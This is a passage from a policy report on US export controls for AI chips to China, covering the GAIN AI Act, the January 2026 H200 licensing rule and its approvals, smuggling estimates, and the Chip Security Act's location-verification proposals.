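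Miller also said that Nvidia's best chips would make Alibaba and Huawei stronger competitors to American cloud companies abroad. Cloud companies often earn higher margins on AI services than the 25% the government planned to take from chip exports, so he thought sales to Chinese cloud firms could cost the rest of the American industry more than the fee brought in.

Anthropic, a long-standing supporter of export controls, also buys a great deal of computing power, so it stood to gain from priority access to chips. As late as October, none of the leading AI companies had published a formal statement on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought they were afraid of Nvidia, which could "move you to the back of the line". Some people told Transformer that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips.

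### The case against

Nvidia attacked the bill within days. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it said on 5 September (Malaya, *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition*, 2025). The company said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist and compared the bill to the diffusion rule. That comparison was reasonable for the September text, which had a nearly worldwide licence requirement, but much weaker for the November text.

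David Sacks argued that selling H20 chips to China would take business from Huawei, which was a reason to oppose the bill even if chips were scarce. By late September he was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). But Beijing was already telling its companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would have lost fewer Chinese sales under the bill than Sacks implied.

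Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, made the industry's case most fully in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He argued that chip controls were originally meant to keep the most advanced technology from China, and that the bill was protectionist because it instead rationed weaker chips to benefit American customers. He also expected the paperwork to slow deliveries to everyone, including Americans.

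Howell was right that the bill was protectionist, but its sponsors probably would not have objected to the description. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), and Warren wanted small businesses and start-ups to no longer have to wait behind "China's tech giants". Howell's claim that the bill would limit chips "not otherwise restricted for Chinese users" was weaker, because his example, the H20, had needed an export licence since April.

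Brookings focused on how the right of first refusal would work in practice. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take the chips at the last minute has less reason to negotiate seriously or offer a high price. Foreign chipmakers could read the public notices and adjust their own offers. And a company that had honestly expected no backlog might look careless a year later, when officials judged its forecast with hindsight. The concern about hindsight is sound, but the one about foreign rivals fits the House bill better than the Senate's, which let sellers keep prices and customers secret. Brookings was arguing against the interests of two of its disclosed donors, Amazon and Microsoft.

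Free-market writers objected to the bill on principle. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called it effectively a price control. The bill set no prices, but it barred sellers from offering China a better price than Americans got. The American Action Forum's Angela Luna argued in *The GAIN AI Act in Context* that the country would do better to expand its own capacity than to give domestic buyers priority.

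Some officials thought the law unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already restrict these exports, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The department did have that power, but the sponsors were acting because it had just used it to allow exports of the H20.

### Were chips scarce?

Nvidia described its supply differently to investors and to Congress.

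| Date | Audience | What Nvidia said |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | Investors | Jensen Huang: "everything is sold out" |
| Early September 2025 | Public, on X | It had "more than enough H100/H200 to satisfy every order without delay" |
| 5 September 2025 | Public, on the bill | The problem "does not exist" |
| 19 November 2025 | Investors | "Cloud GPUs are sold out" |
| 26 August 2026 | Investors | Supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028 |

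Carson and Cass quoted Huang's August remark as a flat statement that H100s and H200s had sold out. Transformer's longer quotation begins "The buzz is", which makes it sound more like he was repeating talk. Nvidia then explained that cloud companies had rented out their chips, while Nvidia itself still had new ones to sell. Both can be true at once, and the explanation also fits the November statement, which was about cloud computing.

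Cloud providers that run out of capacity order more chips, however, and eventually chipmakers run short too. This had happened by August 2026. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling the next year, but Nvidia expected only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. Nvidia's denial may therefore have been accurate for H100s and H200s in September 2025, but the bill's sponsors were right about where the market was heading.

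Nvidia's other claim, that selling H20s had "no impact" on its supply of other products, holds for chips it had already made, because it had a large unsold stock after the April ban and shipping from it would not have delayed anyone. The claim is hard to believe for new production. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who disagreed with Howell, said that Nvidia had more willing customers than chips in every year since 2022, so any chip for China meant one fewer for another buyer. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives this some support, because it disclosed about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China in a single quarter, which shows that there was demand for even this chip elsewhere.

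On the August 2025 call, Nvidia said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in the next quarter, or 4% to 9% of the $54 billion in total revenue it forecast. Giving American buyers priority for that supply would have helped them noticeably but not ended the queues. A year later, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, so the same priority would have freed very few chips.

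The bill would have done more to limit China than to help American start-ups. Its test of whether a company foresaw a backlog took into account what the company had told investors, so after Kress's forecast Nvidia could hardly have certified that it expected none.

### Out of the defence bill

The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. The vote is weak evidence of support for the GAIN AI Act, because senators never voted on the act separately. It was in a package of amendments that Senate leaders considered uncontroversial. Moolenaar had offered the September text as an amendment to the House's defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee (2025), but the House passed its version without any such provision. House and Senate negotiators would decide whether to keep the measure.

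In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had no position on the bill. Within a week, according to Axios, the White House's legislative affairs office had joined Sacks's effort against it, and officials were calling lawmakers, including Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader. With that office involved, Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none". Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) noted that the sponsors had chosen their "America first" framing partly to appeal to the administration, which opposed the bill anyway.

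Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December and told reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI". The same day, Bloomberg reported that the measure was not in the final bill. The full story, carried by Transport Topics as *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, described a fight that set "China hawks and AI safety advocates" against Nvidia and other companies, and counted Microsoft and Amazon among the losers.

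The coalition behind the GAIN AI Act included Republicans and Democrats in both chambers and two of Nvidia's largest customers. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also supported the bill and put its text in his own amendment. But the coalition had no influence over House Republican leaders after the White House called them.

In March 2026, Banks said the Commerce Department's new rule on the H200 had included "much of GAIN AI" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), but he still wanted Congress to pass the bill into law.

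## The H200 approval and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, five days after Bloomberg reported that the GAIN AI Act was out of the defence bill, President Trump said in a social media post that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the revenue, up from 15% on the H20. Trump said that Intel and other chipmakers would get a similar offer. The Commerce Department was still settling the details, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The approval also covered AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

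The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule that put this into effect on 13 January 2026. By the end of May, BIS had licensed almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Most had still not reached the Chinese mainland in November.

### What an exporter has to certify

Every sale still needs a licence. BIS no longer presumes denial for chips of the H200's class or below, provided the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips, the American market and the buyer. The presumption of denial still applies to an exporter who neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before the chips leave.

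Nvidia must also bring its H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to the United States to get a case-by-case review, because the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. An independent laboratory there tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. Its tests would reveal a faster chip shipped under an H200 licence, but they can't show who will use the chips.

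The 25% fee isn't in the rule. The president imposed it the next day through the import tariff, a few hours after a House hearing on the AI race with China, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Two of the certifications resemble Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, and that it will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. CSIS's *Export Controls* noted that some analysts had feared such a diversion. The bill had left to later guidance which chips would count when judging delays. BIS counts any of the company's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery to an American customer could block an H200 sale. However, BIS lets exporters allow for "normal lead times", and it gave American buyers no right to claim the chips. The exporter assesses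 its own order book, and BIS may check the assessment.

The other certifications are about the buyer. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for a military user or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that no such user will have access to them over the internet. It also has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer vetting procedures, and list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

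A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to share the weights of any model trained on the chips with users not named in the licence, unless BIS consents. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS had abandoned the diffusion rule's licensing of model weights eight months earlier, but it now made a narrower control on weights a condition of chip sales.

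Nearly all the information about end use comes from the Chinese buyer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, titled its paper *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s: Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement*. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who signed the letter supporting the GAIN AI Act, called the rule unenforceable in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

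### How many chips the rule allows

The volume limit is the most exact condition. For each chip model, the total processing performance (TPP) that goes to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP that American customers received for use in the United States between the model's launch and the date of the application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, China can receive at most one H200 for every two delivered for use in the United States. Chips that American companies install abroad don't count toward the American total.

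CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, had gone to American customers. The limit is half of that, or 850,000. AMD's MI325X has its own allowance, which on these figures adds the equivalent of fewer than 50,000 H200s, for a total of nearly 900,000. A Chinese order for 500,000 H200s would fit under the limit. A second order of the same size would fit only if Americans had bought another 300,000 by then, and CNAS thought that H200 purchases had largely levelled off.

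McGuire assumed that the two million counted only American sales, so he put the limit at about one million H200s. He added that the older H100 has a separate allowance, perhaps another million. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) likewise estimated up to a million chips in total. CNAS assumed that Washington would license only the chips on which it collected the fee, the H200 and the MI325X. It estimated that China could receive the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS approved every type of chip eligible under the rule.

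McGuire estimated that a million H200s would be enough for the largest AI data centre in the world, and would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% over what its own chips would provide. This implies that he expected Chinese factories to supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s that year.

The limit depends little on the size of the American lead. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine supported by the Center for AI Safety, objected that the current controls do not protect the American advantage in computing power. American companies were moving on to Blackwell chips, which the H200 count does not include, and the limit would stay the same if their lead shrank. John Moolenaar's proposal of the previous August, to hold China's total computing power at 10% of America's, would have tightened automatically in that case.

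### Reactions

Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation published his objection on 8 December, the day of the announcement, and ended by saying he trusted Trump to refuse. He based much of his case on the administration's own AI Action Plan, which treated keeping advanced computing power from adversaries as a matter of national security. He also repeated an argument he and Bryan Burack had made in October, that it made little sense to revive a Chinese industry starved of computing power while American AI companies wanted more of it.

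American Compass already wanted a ban on all such sales, so no list of certificates was likely to satisfy it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies objected that H200 sales would reduce the American lead in computing.

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and Matt Pottinger, who served in the first Trump administration, attacked the decision in a joint New York Times article, *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger, 2025). The headline presents the H200 approval as a continuation of the H20 reversal, but McGuire thought it was a bigger break. Since 2022 Washington had tried to keep as large a lead as possible, and it had refused to allow sales of even older chips because a buyer can combine many of them into a data centre that trains the best models.

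McGuire also worried about commercial competition. If Nvidia exported three million H200s in a year, which would roughly match China's share of its revenue before the controls, Chinese companies might have enough chips to build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud providers. Chris Miller had made a similar point about Alibaba and Huawei. This objection differs from Pottinger's, which concerned the Chinese army, because it would apply even if every buyer were harmless.

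Michael Horowitz, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that competition for AI customers will last for many years, but military competition could peak sooner because many American commanders believe Xi Jinping wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027. A temporary boost to Chinese AI would therefore matter more to the Pentagon than to Microsoft.

The safety side made much the same arguments as the security conservatives. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the rule would allow the export of about 890,000 chips. It concluded that they would seriously strengthen China's most advanced AI and that Washington could not control what China did with them. At Davos the week after the rule, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

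Democrats in Congress criticised the sales more bluntly than Republicans did. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales risked speeding up China's bid for technological and military dominance. Most Republicans avoided criticising the president in public, but sources told Axios that several Republicans and staff in both chambers were unhappy (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026).

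At a hearing the day after BIS released the rule, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there "freely", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Because the rule set conditions on sales, his warning did not directly condemn it.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment thought the alarm was premature. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins 2025), he agreed that the decision was a sharp break and that Trump appeared to have got nothing for it, since Xi had agreed to a trade truce in October without being offered chips. But he argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the type. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year if sales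 were unlimited, cutting the American advantage in installed computing power from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. He argued that selling a couple of hundred thousand would leave most of the advantage intact, and that many of those would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad.

He expected Washington to let the chips out slowly, as it had in the Gulf, where six months passed between Trump's announcements and the first licences. Four departments have a say in each licence, BIS can cap the quantity, and officials can revoke a licence later. He was more worried about allies, because the Netherlands and Japan had accepted losses on chipmaking equipment after Washington told them the restrictions were vital.

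In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, ITIF supported the sales but opposed the 25% fee, which it thought would weaken American companies competing against subsidised Chinese ones. It wanted the administration to use the trade talks to secure access to the Chinese market instead.

### The dependence argument

The administration mainly defended the sales by arguing that they would keep China reliant on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to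 China after Huang's exit* (2026).

ITIF explained the mechanism most fully. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its software platform, CUDA, which has the largest collection of libraries and tools and works directly with the common frameworks for building AI models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN, which works best with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. Switching platforms is slow and costly, so a lab that has switched may not want to go back. Selling H200s to Chinese labs keeps them on CUDA by removing a reason to leave.

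The second half of the argument is that money Chinese companies spend on H200s doesn't go to Huawei. Huawei then has less to invest and fewer customers to report problems with its products, while Nvidia puts the revenue into its next generation of chips. ITIF added that Huawei was a more serious rival than comparisons of single chips suggest. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwells, and the company planned a system of 8,192 chips for 2026.

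But that strategy uses a lot of chips. With 200,000 chips, the upper estimate of its 2025 output, Huawei could build about 520 CloudMatrix systems or two dozen 8,192-chip systems.

Huawei's limited output is also the main problem with the argument that H200 sales would take revenue from Huawei. An H200 displaces a Huawei sale only if the buyer would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip and Huawei had one to sell. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s, while McGuire's figures imply a domestic supply equivalent to about 400,000. If a million H200s had arrived, orders for another million would have gone unfilled, and Huawei could still have sold everything it made.

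ITIF repeated the claim, made earlier about the H20, that China had spare computing power. It put China's share of the world's capacity at about a quarter and the US share at 44%. If China did have computing power to spare, an H200 sold there could displace a Huawei chip. But ITIF also wrote that Chinese companies badly wanted H200s.

Phillips-Robins's second answer was that officials in Beijing had already signalled that they would make companies keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips to fill the gaps. That policy guarantees Huawei customers. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third Council on Foreign Relations expert, wrote that Beijing buys technology today to learn how to build it.

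ITIF drew the opposite lesson, taking Beijing's September 2025 order to stop buying Nvidia's chips as proof that the American ban had been doing what China wanted. That is a fair point against the ban, but Beijing can also block sales that Washington permits.

The software half of the argument is stronger. A lab that trains its models on H200s keeps writing code for CUDA even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. How much this matters depends on how many H200s the lab can get.

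### Licences and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Mast used his powers under the 2018 export control law to publish BIS's licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) said companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

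Approval was one of several steps, and other reporting allows a rough comparison with what followed. The last three figures come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS licensed, in the same months | 879,868 |
| Beijing might admit in total, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
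| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had received | About 10,000 each |

The number of chips BIS approved is about 98% of CNAS's estimate of the most that the rule allowed for the H200 and MI325X, although BIS refused or had not yet approved about three-quarters of the chips that companies asked for. Phillips-Robins had expected officials to ration the licences, but Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

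The records also show that the certifications excluded little. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. These four account for 31% of the total. The rule bars "military end users" under BIS's own definition and companies on certain BIS lists, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list, so a company on that list can still qualify.

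McGuire said the figure called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. He spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Inquisitr noted that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, which weakens the criticism for those companies. Commerce replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements, and Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

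In May 2026 Reuters reported that none of the approved companies had received any H200s. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that the number shipped to China or Hong Kong was trivial, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Also in July, Chinese officials told companies that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, and that they should prefer Chinese processors for inference.

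The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) understood that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong, where the chips were to stay, could not supply the power to run them.

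The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. If those sales had covered all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been about $5,500. Chinese dealers were then offering eight-chip H200 servers for over 6 million yuan, or more than $100,000 per chip. Either most of the chips were still unsold, or the two people who gave Reuters the number overstated it.

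The dealers' price had tripled in a year, which is good evidence that Chinese companies were short of computing power and that Beijing was willing to keep them short. This counts against the claim that the sales would deprive Huawei of customers. James wrote that Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market, and the American licences did not prevent it. Phillips-Robins cited Huawei's own forecast that it would not match the H200 until late 2027. Huawei's customers have kept buying from it anyway, partly because Beijing leaves them little choice.

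The opponents' fears had not come true by November either. A few firms with 10,000 chips each are far short of the three million that McGuire had imagined. But it was Beijing that limited the purchases, and it could change its mind. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if the figure is right, are equivalent to one and a half times China's own supply in 2026, based on McGuire's numbers. With licences already granted, Beijing could take the chips it needed for training and refuse the rest, a choice it would not have had under a ban.

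Nvidia stopped these shipments in November 2026. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave investors no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported. She had left the chips out of the next quarter's forecast.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US limits. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in their best quarter. The US or Chinese government could still stop the order, as each had done with similar Nvidia chips in 2025.

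## The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are

The licensing records that Brian Mast published in November 2026 cover only the AI chips that companies asked permission to sell to China, not those smuggled there. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch smugglers, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later. Huizenga's main partner was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be.

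### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in Taiwan in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, disagreed, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports, calling chip smuggling "just a fact" and worrying that what his agents caught was "just the tip of the iceberg".

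Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They had no shipment counts, so they built a model from press investigations. They multiplied the number of Chinese vendors selling banned chips by the number each sold in a year, made a similar calculation for a second smuggling route, and weighted the two results by how likely each seemed. Their vendor figures, which the research group Epoch AI later reused, run from 38 to 150 vendors and from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. Seventy-five vendors selling 1,600 chips each would come to 120,000, while the two lowest figures give about 8,000 and the two highest 1.8 million. Because the result depends so much on these guesses, their range is very wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

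Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch calculated the amount in two ways. The first extended the vendor model, which covers the Chinese end of the trade, to 2025 and gave about 700,000. The second listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate sales channels, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gave about 530,000. Both calculations use some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The second also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch guessed was about a quarter but thought could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

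Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list. One is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so went.

The other is the Justice Department's largest case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two other men connected with the company. Prosecutors allege that the men sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports allegations that the men set out dummy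 servers with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The department's 2025 cases were far smaller. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, which apparently reached China according to a plea deal, about 1,600 for ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s for Janford Realtor. These total under 4,000 chips, so the best-established cases are far smaller than the estimates, which rely on allegations that nobody had proved in court when Epoch published.

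Chinese models provide some further evidence of smuggling. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Reports have also linked Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to restricted chips. That alone does not point to smuggling, because until November 2026 a Chinese lab could generally rent the same chips legally in another country's data centre. A check on the chips' location would have found nothing wrong.

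### Timing a reply

Most supporters of the bill have in mind a location check based on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so the server can verify which chip answered.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and the answer together covered at most 3,000 kilometres, and the chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away:

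maximum distance = speed × reply time ÷ 2

In practice the limit is tighter because internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to an engineer at the chip company Rambus in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example with real network timings. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest server is in Osaka. A signal between them takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. IAPS considers this enough to rule out China. If the company resells the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 kilometres. The area within that distance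 of Osaka includes Japan and much of China, so the chip could be in either country.

Tokyo is only about 400 kilometres from Osaka. The limit is much larger because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. If the formula used the full speed of light, the Tokyo chip's limit would be 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to reach Shanghai, so anyone using that stricter standard would want a server closer to Tokyo.

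A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. IAPS found that signals between Seoul and Shanghai took about 350 milliseconds on average for a round trip, roughly as long as signals between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. Officials can use the check to clear a chip, but a failed check only gives them a reason to investigate.

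Using several servers can narrow down a chip's location, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends this particularly for chips near the border of a restricted country. The Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the method, so the Action Fund's figure is towards the optimistic end, but even a rough location can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

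IAPS accepts that a capable government could probably fool the system some of the time. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is worth having because it stops low-effort attempts.

The check also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, and Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. BIS can learn something from a missing response only if it knows that the chip exists and should have reported by now, so Avellar and Grunewald want a central register of exported chips.

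Grunewald and Fist retell a case from The Information that shows what the check might add. A Chinese company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a data centre there. The chips stayed in the data centre long enough to get past any Nvidia inspection, and some weeks later the smugglers shipped them to China. With regular timed checks, the chips would have passed in Malaysia and then all stopped passing at about the same time. BIS would have known which 2,400 chips were missing and who had bought them, too late to recover them but in time to refuse the broker's next order. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case would also have failed, because a machine that doesn't work can't sign a message.

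### What the bill requires

Cotton's original Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was outside its approved location, was held by someone other than the approved user, or had been tampered with. Commerce and the Pentagon would then have studied further security mechanisms.

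The sponsors softened the bill in stages. In July 2025, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and let sellers use inspections or certificates instead of electronic checks. In the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Huizenga softened the bill further when he offered it as an addition to the defence bill in June 2026.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
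|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 |
| Accepted checks | Location verification by any feasible technique | Inspections, certificates from a trusted company, timed signals or other methods |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
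| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require any it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Methods it must study | Preventing tampering, checking what a chip is computing, changing how an illicitly acquired chip works | Preventing tampering |
| Chips in the United States | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the checks burden American competitiveness unduly and Commerce makes two further findings |

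Under the June text, Commerce could treat buyers differently according to risk. An American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to certify regularly that it could account for all its chips. A small Malaysian reseller might have to accept timed checks, and a data centre with no internet connection could admit inspectors.

Both versions would let BIS check the ownership and location of any exported chip, keep a record of where each one is and who is using it, and make companies supply the information. But Huizenga's text requires Commerce to impose checks only as far as they are consistent with the recommendations in its own report, so a department that disliked the idea could recommend something very mild.

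### Why the camps agreed on this one

| Group | Camp | Reasons for backing the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety group | Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024; location checks need no back doors or new hardware |
| FDD Action | Security conservatives | Chinese AI companies use smuggled chips because their own are worse; BIS can't keep up without technical help |
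| Heritage Action | Security conservatives | Tracking helps keep advanced chips out of China, the main adversary in AI |

The Action Fund and FDD Action could each have given the other's reasons for supporting the bill. The Action Fund even makes the more military argument, that smuggled chips power Chinese missile simulations. Its evidence is thin, since the example in its longer case for the bill is an American company that pleaded guilty over chip software, not smuggled AI chips.

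The bill was easy to agree on mainly because it doesn't limit any lawful sale. People who had disagreed about selling H20s to China or capping exports to Poland could all accept that a chip Washington had barred from China shouldn't be there. The bill also had some appeal for people who wanted more exports, because Cotton's text says, as the Action Fund does, that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to more countries. Security conservatives who oppose selling to China can accept this, because the extra chips would go to other countries.

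Republicans could also support the bill without opposing the president. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, and Huizenga and John Moolenaar both cited the plan when they promoted the bill. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act had no similar recommendation to cite.

Some safety researchers, including Avellar and Grunewald, also see location checks as groundwork for international agreements on AI, a purpose the camp's lobbyists do not mention. A government enforcing a limit on dangerous training would also want to know how the chips are being used. Cotton's bill directed Commerce to study ways of checking this, but Huizenga's June text omits this instruction and exempts all chips in the United States. The bill now requires nothing on the questions that would have divided the camps, such as whether the government should monitor American data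 centres.

### Back doors, cost and mandates

Nvidia's slogan against the idea was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Some critics compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American law enforcement to read users' messages. The government abandoned that chip after a public outcry. *The Chip Security Act*, a list of objections and answers from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that timing software would show only a chip's approximate region. It says the software couldn't read data or stop the chip working, and that the chip's owner would control it.

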